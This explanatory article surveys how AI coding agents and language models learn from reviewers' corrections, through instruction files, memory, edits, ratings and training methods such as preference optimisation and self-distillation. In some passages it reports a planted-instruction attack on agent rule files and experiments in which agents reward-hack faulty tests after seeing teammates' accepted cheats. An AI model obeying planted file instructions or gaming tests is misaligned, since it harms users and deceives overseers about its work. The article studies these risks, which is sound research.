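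The same sentence could make an agent ignore the payment rule. Suppose the company has retired the old function but its code still contains 50 calls to it. An agent that follows the existing code will add another. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date, so their remedy is better suited to teams that have finished changing their code than to teams that are halfway through. A team in the middle of a change could state in the rule that it takes precedence over the remaining calls, then remove that exception once those calls are gone.

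A rule can also apply in situations its author did not intend. Aliabadi had told agents to stop and ask before doing optional work when a deadline was close. In the replays, the agents read the current date from the computer and compared it with deadlines in an old copy of the files. The deadlines looked close, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined one of the tasks in all six runs. The payment rule could also be applied wrongly if one of the company's older products still depends on the retired function.

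False entries are a more serious risk, because someone may add them on purpose. If an attacker gets a line into AGENTS.md that recommends a function with a security hole, every agent that loads the file receives that line as an instruction. By Xu and Wu's account of how models rank their inputs, the line has more authority there than it would on a web page. *Harness Engineering* describes some defences. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, loads instruction files only from folders the user has marked as trusted. An agent called Hermes scans each file for wording typical of attacks and blocks the whole file if it finds any. Such a scan probably wouldn't catch a plausible lie about which payment function to use, and a false alarm would block all the team's genuine rules.

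### What a team can do with text

When rules are kept outside the model, a team can find and delete a planted or mistaken one, which it couldn't do with a lesson stored in the model's weights. It can also limit a rule to one folder or project, so a rule about payments in one product needn't affect another.

Text also remains usable when the model changes. In two of Aliabadi's replays, Gemini 3.8 Flash worked with the same files as the Claude models, unchanged. This partly addresses the problem of having to explain the payment function again whenever a new version arrives.

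A team can test whether it still needs a rule by removing it and repeating the task that prompted it. In one of Aliabadi's replays, the original mistake was quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided this mistake in all three runs without the rule, so the rule may have been unnecessary by then. Three runs can't prove that, but more would be quick and cheap, since all 30 replays with that model took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

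Errors in the text can go unnoticed even when people can read it. Aliabadi had AI models audit the collection for statements that were no longer true. The best model found about half of the 47 known cases in a single pass, and all nine audits missed 12 of them. The models were good at finding contradictions between files but poor at finding statements that only the project's history could disprove. A rule about a payment function that the company has since brought back might be one of those statements.

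### Rejected work can still influence other agents

Agents that share a project also have each other's work in their context, sometimes with the result of its review. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this affects them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told the agent not to cheat, for example by writing code that just returns the answer the faulty test expects, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Vaid calls the cheating "reward hacking", a term more often used for what models do in training, though all the models here were frozen.

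Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file with their teammates' code. Software had marked each solution as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so the software accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

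Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows them how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

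Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The effect was also weaker when it passed through written notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation than agents that hadn't (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is mildly reassuring for written memory, although Vaid leaves open what happens if an accepted cheat enters a memory that many agents share.

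Corrections worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted. Where the correction appeared also mattered. In a separate experiment, an honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped made almost no difference when it appeared in the shared code file instead of the chat.

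Similarly, if a reviewer misses one call to the payment function and the code is merged, later agents will have an accepted example to copy. They should be less likely to do so than Vaid's agents, because the new function gives them a legitimate way to finish the task. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them from spreading. In the meantime, a team that saves its past reviews as memory would be wise to keep the rule and the corrected line and leave out the rejected line.

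## What does a correction tell a learner, and what does it leave out?

When someone writes a rule in an instruction file, they have already decided what the agent should do differently. Reviewers' everyday corrections are less complete. To train a model on one, a developer has to work out what the flaw was, what caused it and what the right answer would have been, and the correction may reveal only some of this.

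### From comments to silence

If the agent calls the old payment function again, the reviewer might comment on the line, edit it, reject or accept the whole pull request, click a rating button, or do nothing.

| Response | The flaw | Its cause | The right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Usually clear | Clear if the reviewer explains it | Clear if the reviewer suggests a fix |
| Edit | Visible in the changed text | Unknown | One acceptable version |
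| Rejection | Somewhere in the work, or in the request itself | Unknown | Unknown |
| Acceptance | None that seemed worth fixing | Not applicable | The work itself, if the reviewer checked it |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on the whole answer | Unknown | The answer itself, after a thumbs-up |
| Silence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only a comment can explain why the reviewer wanted a change. An edit shows the right answer more exactly than a comment does, but someone who sees just the old line and the new one can't tell whether the reviewer replaced a retired function, fixed a bug or preferred a shorter name. A rejection is even vaguer, because a reviewer may turn down a pull request over one line or because the team no longer wants the feature.

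A detailed comment can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers were more likely than people to point out a weakness and propose a fix in the same comment. Yet projects adopted only 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. A model trained on every review comment would learn from many suggestions that projects never used.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much the detail in a correction helps. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, many about programming or mathematics, and had another model plant errors in the answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. Two models then tried to improve the flawed answers, either without feedback or with one of three kinds of feedback.

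| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, being told only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. But a capable model can often find errors like these unaided, because they conflict with general knowledge or with the rest of the answer. A model could not tell from rereading its answer that a company has retired a function, so being told only that the answer is wrong would probably help much less in that case. The models also used the feedback only as context for a single revision, and their weights did not change.

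### Stars and clicks at eBay

Ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied eBay's automatic translations of product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers had left 148,000 ratings of up to five stars on 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual annotators rescored 1,000 of the titles, and their scores did not correlate with the shoppers'. One title, for bean seeds in three colours, averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, so the task itself was part of the problem. Many titles are just strings of keywords, which makes a four-star rating hard to interpret.

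When the researchers trained a translation model directly on the ratings, it did no better than before, and shuffling the ratings made no difference. Training only on five-star translations improved it greatly, but so did training on the same number of translations chosen at random. The model apparently benefited from training on more product titles and learned nothing from the ratings.

Shoppers' searches were more useful than the stars, which had added nothing. When someone typed a query in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers checked how many of the query's words the title contained. A shopper who types *candado* to find a bicycle lock would probably prefer that word in the title to *cerradura*, another Spanish word for a lock. Training on these matches raised the share of search words that appeared in translated titles from 46% to 68%. Training on the clicked titles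 alone reached 63%, so the matches added a modest five points or so. Like an edit, a search query includes part of the right answer, because it contains words the shopper wanted to see.

### Are follow-up messages reliable?

People often correct chatbots by replying to them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, followed earlier work in sorting negative replies into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

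*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, 3.89% of which contained any feedback. The two counts cover different samples and probably define feedback differently. The feedback was often as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

The vagueness comes partly from the interface. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback: users lacked common ground with the model, and they had trouble verifying its answers, expressing complaints, and making those complaints informative. The researchers then built an interface to lower these barriers. The 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

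Users rarely praise a model, and their praise can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' data, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Users may also thank a model out of politeness even when its answer failed.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint in its context and once from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the results. Using the complaints gave better scores in three of four comparisons on short test questions, but worse scores in all four on longer, more detailed requests. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess people's unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Their software also found only 36% of the messages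 that contained feedback in a hand-labelled sample, so the mixed results don't show that the users themselves were unreliable.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring instead. In real conversations, the larger of their two models resolved 70% of users' complaints when it revised an answer without seeing the complaint, and 89% when it saw the complaint. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. But an AI judge comparing the two revisions often preferred the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance.

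This objection may apply to Liu and colleagues' results, since they also used an AI judge. But the evidence for it is weaker for real conversations than for planted errors. A person who checked whether the revisions resolved real complaints agreed with the software only slightly more often than by chance. Replies can clearly help a model repair the answer they refer to, but whether they make good training data is still disputed.

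An accurate complaint from one user may still be a poor guide to what other users want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each complaint should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments.

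### Edits based on what the model couldn't know

Experts' edits look like better material to learn from. A doctor who revises an AI-written note knows the subject, has a reason to get it right, and leaves the full text from before and after the edit. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 anonymised notes from real appointments in more than 50 medical specialties. A commercial AI scribe drafted each note from the conversation between clinician and patient, and the clinician then edited it.

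They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might add a laboratory result or something a colleague mentioned. The edit improves the note, but a model trained on it learns to write laboratory results that are not in its inputs, and may make one up for the next patient.

The 45% is a rough estimate. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers then checked 20 of those and confirmed 16, or 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6%. Because the check was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a half. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the notes the model didn't flag contained no such edits.

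Jeong and colleagues split each revision into the smallest changes that have a single purpose, and sort these in three ways:

- A clinical edit changes the medical content, such as replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin". A non-clinical edit changes only the format or style.
- A clinical edit is grounded if the model could have made it from the information it was given, and ungrounded if it couldn't.
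- Most clinicians would make a global edit. A personal edit reflects one clinician's preference, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs.

Monday's comment about the payment function may also be ungrounded, if nothing in the agent's context showed that the function was retired. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, makes a similar distinction. Its rules for identifying user pushback exclude messages that add information the agent could not have had.

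A retired function differs from a laboratory result because the function will still be retired the next time the model writes code. Once the team has recorded that fact in written memory, the same edit would be grounded in information the model has. A laboratory result applies to one patient on one day, so the remedy there is to give the scribe access to the results.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

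Hospitals and vendors don't publish clinicians' edits, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset of edits from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. They had three small models summarise 5,821 hospital stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary the patient's clinician had written, first in facts and then in style.

Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits, with three reviewing each one, and judged all 25 reasonable. In 21, the medical content matched the clinician's summary, and the other four didn't change the medical content.

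The researchers next trained each model on the edited versions of its own drafts. The table gives two of their measures: overlap in medical terms with the clinician's summary, scored from 0 to 1, and factual accuracy against the patient's notes, rated from 1 to 5.

| Model | Overlap before and after training | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
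| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training, the summaries overlapped more with those clinicians write but were less faithful to the patient's records, so overlap alone would have made the training look successful.

To prevent the harm, Jeong and colleagues filtered the edits before training. GPT-5.5 compared each draft with its edited version and the patient's notes, and labelled every edit in the three ways. Software then undid the unwanted edits by deleting insertions, restoring deletions and putting back the original wording. One filter undid ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also undid personal edits.

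With the filtered edits, the models kept much of their gain in overlap and lost little or no accuracy, even though they wrote longer summaries, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 words to 220 with the first filter. As the researchers removed more of the ungrounded edits, accuracy rose steadily and the gains in overlap barely changed, so those edits had apparently caused most of the loss of accuracy while adding little to overlap.

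The stricter filter is harder to assess. It made Qwen and Llama the most faithful to the notes but reduced their gains in overlap, so it probably removed some useful edits. GPT-5.5 was bad at recognising personal edits, agreeing with the nurse practitioners on 13 of 25, which is about chance. The nurse practitioners themselves were unanimous on only 16. For grounding, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians on 78% of the edits to Gemma's drafts, which was accurate enough for the filter to prevent most of the harm.

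Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten hospital stays without knowing which model wrote each one. In eight of the ten, they found the untrained model's summary better grounded than the one from the model trained on raw edits. With the first filter, the trained model matched or beat the untrained one in nine. With the stricter filter, it did so in only six, which doesn't fit the automatic scores well, though ten stays are too few for a firm conclusion.

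The study's main weakness is that nobody trained a model on the 30,000 real notes. Busy clinicians may edit differently from GPT-5.5, which both simulated the edits and filtered them, though the findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, in which case the filter removed some edits that a model with the full record could have made. Overlap with a clinician's summary also doesn't prove that a summary is useful for treating the patient.

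### Corrections that nobody makes

Filtering out misleading corrections doesn't help with flaws that nobody notices, because those flaws leave no correction at all. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, notes that omissions are particularly hard to catch because the clinician has to notice what is missing. In the studies it covers, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but the remaining errors were in notes that someone had approved.

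Suppose a scribe's drafts contain 100 wrong drug names and 100 omitted symptoms, and clinicians catch 90 of the wrong names and 30 of the omissions. A developer who counts the corrections will conclude that wrong drug names are three times as common as omissions. If each omission is in a different note, training a model on the final notes will also use 70 notes with a missing symptom as examples of good work.

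Reviewers also leave flaws they notice when fixing them is more trouble than leaving them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that editing an AI-drafted reply may take a doctor longer than writing one from scratch. A doctor in a hurry might send a clumsy draft unchanged, and the record would show an acceptance. Another might delete the draft and start again, which would leave no edit to learn from.

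Acceptance is similarly ambiguous in programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, shared by open-source developers. The developers kept 59.4% of the agents' code in what they committed. The share was 65.0% when the agent wrote practically all the committed code and 55.9% when person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure may reflect better code or less scrutiny. A model trained to produce code that developers keep would get the same reward either way.

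A draft can also go unused without being rejected. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. But the software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of messages got no response. Many of the unused drafts may have been good answers to messages that didn't need one.

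Asking people for an explicit verdict doesn't fill the gap, because most of them don't give one. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes, or 4.7%. If they chose unusually good or bad notes, their evaluations misrepresent the rest.

Some researchers try to infer the preferences of readers who give no feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid participants as they read models' answers. Adding these data raised the accuracy of predictions about which answers people preferred from 55% to 64%. The predictions were still wrong more than a third of the time, and the method requires a webcam pointed at the reader. It also doesn't show what was wrong with a line that a reader looked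 at for a long time.

A frozen model makes the shortage of explanations worse, since reviewers gain little by explaining things to an agent that will forget them. The corrections available for training today are probably less informative than those people would write for a model that could learn from them.

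## How can a correction be turned into a change in the weights?

To train a model on a correction, a developer has to decide which texts the model should become more likely to write and which less likely. Suppose that after Monday's review the developer has the code that called the old payment function, the reviewer's corrected version, a record of the rejection, and the comment explaining it. Each of these can be used in a different training method.

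| Method | Data needed | What training does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The task and the corrected version | Makes the corrected version more likely | The model copies everything in that version, good or bad |
| Preference | The task, the original and the corrected version | Makes the corrected version more likely relative to the original | The gap widens but the model's writing gets worse |
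| Reward | The task, the answer and a number for the reaction | Makes highly rewarded answers more likely | The number doesn't show which part was at fault |
| Learning from words | The task, the answer and the comment | Makes the model answer as if it had already read the comment | The model follows a wrong comment, or applies a right one too widely |

In the formulas below, x is the full context, including the task, y is the model's original answer, and y′ is the corrected version. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y given x. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which is easier to work with.

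### Imitating the corrected version

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to write what the reviewer wrote. Given n corrections, training makes this average as large as possible:

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x)

After enough examples, the model is more likely to call the new payment function in similar code. But the formula doesn't distinguish the reviewer's change from the rest of the code. If the reviewer altered one line of a 200-line pull request, the model is trained to copy all 200 equally, including any flaws the reviewer missed. It is also trained to copy a reviewer's additions that it had no basis for, which is why Jeong and colleagues filtered clinicians' edits before training on them.

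Imitation can also make a model as weak as whoever wrote the text. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on uncorrected chatbot answers from real conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer who treats every unedited answer as a good example risks the same result.

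### Preferring it to the original

A reviewer in a hurry may improve a draft without making it good. The developer can still learn from the direction of the change by training the model to favour the corrected version over the original. A common way to do this, direct preference optimisation, makes the following score as large as possible for each pair:

log σ( β [ log (π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) ] )

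Here π₀ is the model before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to π₀. At the start both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ gives 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the corrected version while halving that of the original, the two logarithms become about +0.69 and −0.69. Their difference is about 1.39, multiplying by β gives 0.139, and σ(0.139) is about 0.53. Further training pushes this figure towards 1.

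This method targets the reviewer's change better than imitation does. The two versions of the code are identical up to the line with the payment function, so everything before that line cancels out of the formula.

However, the score depends only on how probable the corrected version is relative to the original. If the probability of the corrected version falls by half and that of the original falls by nine tenths, the score still improves, and the lost probability goes to texts that nobody has reviewed. Misra and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions before measuring the results.

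### Turning reactions into a number

Many reactions, such as a programmer ignoring a suggestion, include no corrected text for the model to imitate. The developer can instead assign the reaction a number, called a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

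Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example from Cursor's autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types. Suppose a suggestion should appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The developer can give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

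0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 60% chance of being accepted gets an average reward of 0.35. One with a 10% chance gets an average of -0.15, so the model does better by not showing it. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on things like the suggestion's size.

The calculation behind the update assumes that the current model produced the answers. Once training changes the model, the old reactions are to an earlier version, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. Jackson and colleagues say one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor has also trained its coding agent on users' responses, and a round for that model takes about five hours.

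A reward doesn't show where an answer went wrong. If a reviewer rejects 200 lines of code because of one call to the old function, the simplest form of reinforcement learning discourages all 200. Over thousands of reviews, the penalties on the harmless lines average out, because the old function appears in rejected code more often than they do. But one team may not have thousands of reviews involving its payment function.

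### Which of the three works best?

When a user edits a draft, the developer gets data for all three methods: a text to imitate, a pair of texts to compare, and a measure of how much the user changed, which can serve as a negative reward. Misra and colleagues used this overlap to compare the methods, mathematically and then in experiments.

In their analysis, how well imitation works depends on how far each edit moves the draft toward the ideal version. Suppose a user has at least a 20% chance of turning any given draft into the ideal. The edits then close at least 20% of the gap between the model's drafts and the ideal. A model that imitated the edited texts perfectly might still have up to 80% of the gap left, and collecting more edits of the same kind wouldn't help.

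Preference learning has no such floor, but it depends on a strong assumption about users. If an ideal model would write version B three times as often as version A, users must be three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. The edits must also cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. The reward method doesn't need that assumption about users, but the original model must already write good answers reasonably often, and the edit cost must be simple enough to predict. Under all three guarantees, halving the error that more data can remove takes about four times as many edits.

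The experiments covered only the imitation and preference methods, because the reward method proved hard to implement. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model edited them to suit hidden preferences such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A "strong" user enforced every preference, while a "weak" user enforced only a random selection each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, then tested every trained model with the strong user. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to the draft's length, so lower is better.

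| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation fit the theory well. Training the model to imitate thorough edits reduced the editing its summaries needed by over 40%, while training it on partial edits hardly reduced it at all. Preference learning worked better than imitation on partial edits, but when trained on the thorough editor's summaries, it did worse than the untrained model. The theory doesn't predict that failure, and the repetitive text may have contributed to it.

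Adding the two objectives worked far better on summaries than either alone, but on emails with partial edits it was barely better than no training. The last method in the table trains the other three models, tries each of them during use, and increasingly picks the one whose output needs the least editing. It was never the best, but in its worst setting it trailed the best method by only about 0.16, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference. Adding the objectives did about as well by this measure.

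The pattern held when a different model simulated the user in testing, but none of the edits in these experiments came from people. Real reviewers probably resemble the weak user more than the strong one, since they often fix only what bothers them most. That makes pure imitation a poor default for everyday corrections.

### Rewriting the answer from the comment

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders training methods by how much of a written critique they keep, from those that use its full wording to those that reduce it to one number.

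Early methods used the comment to produce a better answer, then trained the model to imitate that answer. Scheurer and colleagues tried this with summaries in 2022. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to code and called it imitation learning from language feedback. The model attempted simple programming problems. When all its attempts at a problem failed, a person picked one and explained the mistake, for example that the program added up every number in a list instead of every other number. A second model rewrote the program using the explanation. If the rewrite passed the problem's tests, the researchers trained the original model to produce it from the problem alone.

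After training on the rewrites, the model solved 36% of new problems on a single attempt, up from 26%. Training on the benchmark's own solutions to the same problems gave 22%, and training on people's corrected programs gave 33%. Chen and colleagues think the rewrites helped more than the benchmark's solutions because they were closer to what the model would have written, so the weights needed less adjustment.

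The researchers report using 122 comments, not counting 50 whose rewrites never passed the tests. Even with those included, that is very few for a gain of ten points. But the method depends on the quality of the rewrites, and the second model produced a correct rewrite less often when a comment covered more bugs. The method also needs a way to reject bad rewrites. Tests can do this for code, but for summaries the researchers had to ask a language model which rewrite best followed the comment.

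### Rescoring the answer after the user replies

Kleine Buening and colleagues remove the rewriting step. Their method, self-distillation, works because a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. Distillation normally trains one model to match the probabilities of a better one. In self-distillation, the better model is the same model with the reply in its context.

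The model first answers a request, and the user replies. Software then adds the reply to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, it goes through its old one and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The training signal for the token in position i compares this with the original probability:

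Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here o is the user's reply, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for YES or NO only. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

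| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.30 | 0.60 | log(0.60 / 0.30) ≈ +0.69 |
| The comma after it | 0.40 | 0.02 | log(0.02 / 0.40) ≈ −3.0 |

Training therefore encourages the "YES" and strongly discourages the comma that led into an explanation. A thumbs-down would have discouraged both. A token whose probability doesn't change gets a signal of zero.

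The same update can be described as reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities without the reply and its probabilities with it. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. During each step, the developer holds the probabilities with the reply fixed as the target. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's unstated rating of it minus a correction term. One assumption is that the model treats the reply as evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes, which real models don't do.

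The formula suggests that training is limited in how well it can teach the model new facts, because the update weights each possible token by the model's current probability of writing it. If the surrounding code mentions the new payment function, the model will sometimes choose it, and training can encourage that choice. If the name appears nowhere in the context, the model almost never writes it, so training mostly discourages the old function without teaching the new one.

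### Did self-distillation improve the models?

For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 logged conversations between real users and chatbots, which gave about 50,000 exchanges with a user reply to learn from. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the chatbots' answers, so the four models learned from replies to other models' answers. The scores below are percentages before and after training. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and the hard prompts come from ArenaHard-v2, a test of mathematics and programming.

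| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained on demonstrations | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

All four models got better at following instructions and at the general test, though most gains were small. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, about an eighth of its score. The researchers suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a reply implies about the answer. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, stayed level or rose slightly.

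These conversations made up about 3% of a larger collection and were chosen because they contained signs of feedback. When trained on 14,000 conversations picked at random, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 on hard prompts. Irrelevant replies seem to do little harm. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the signal was close to zero throughout the email.

Self-distillation can also adapt a model to one person. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its untrained version in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the judge was told to ignore factual errors, so this experiment shows only that the model learned a style.

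Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, got worse results with the same method, self-distillation. They trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 exchanges from a different selection of the same collection, and its scores fell on all four of their tests, including a drop from 44.5% to 41.8% on AlpacaEval. A second model, Ministral3-14B, also scored lower on all four. Li and colleagues were comparing self-distillation with their own method and trained only a small set of added weights, so they may not have got the best results it can produce. Their data was also weak, as an AI annotator rated only 50.4% of users' first replies as relevant, supported by the conversation, specific and possible to act on. Self-distillation evidently can improve a model from ordinary replies, but it doesn't do so reliably.

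### Giving the model a diagnosis

Some replies show that something failed but not why. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes an agent that made up a customer's name and searched for it instead of asking the customer. The search returned only "user not found". When the researchers rescored the agent's actions using this message, the penalty fell mainly on the name it chose, as if a different invented name would have been fine. The real mistake was searching before asking, and rescoring with a written diagnosis can put the penalty there. In a test with simulated shop customers, a small model trained with diagnoses scored 33.9, and adding the raw messages raised the score only to 34.0.

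*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that self-distillation from raw error messages made its model worse when successful attempts were scarce. Much of the decline disappeared when the model first identified which decision had caused each failure and recorded a lesson from it.

Lessons can also cover more than one attempt. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two text-based puzzle games without knowing the rules. After a batch of games, each model wrote down what it had learned, such as which moves fail. The researchers then trained it to play as if those notes were in its context, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Adding notes to the context helped only up to a point, but training on them improved the models further. The notes also worked much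 better than the raw records of the games. A team might be able to train its written memory into the weights this way, although puzzle games have much clearer rules than code review.

Cursor used written hints to train a commercial model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one reward at the end gives little information about any single step. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

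When the model calls a tool that isn't available, Cursor goes back to the point just before the mistake and inserts a hint into the context, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" with the list of tools. With the hint, the model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then removes the hint and trains the model to match those probabilities on that turn only. The reward for the whole session still guides the rest of the training. Cursor applied the technique to many habits, from coding style to the way the model communicates, but gives no figures for how much the hints contributed to the finished model.

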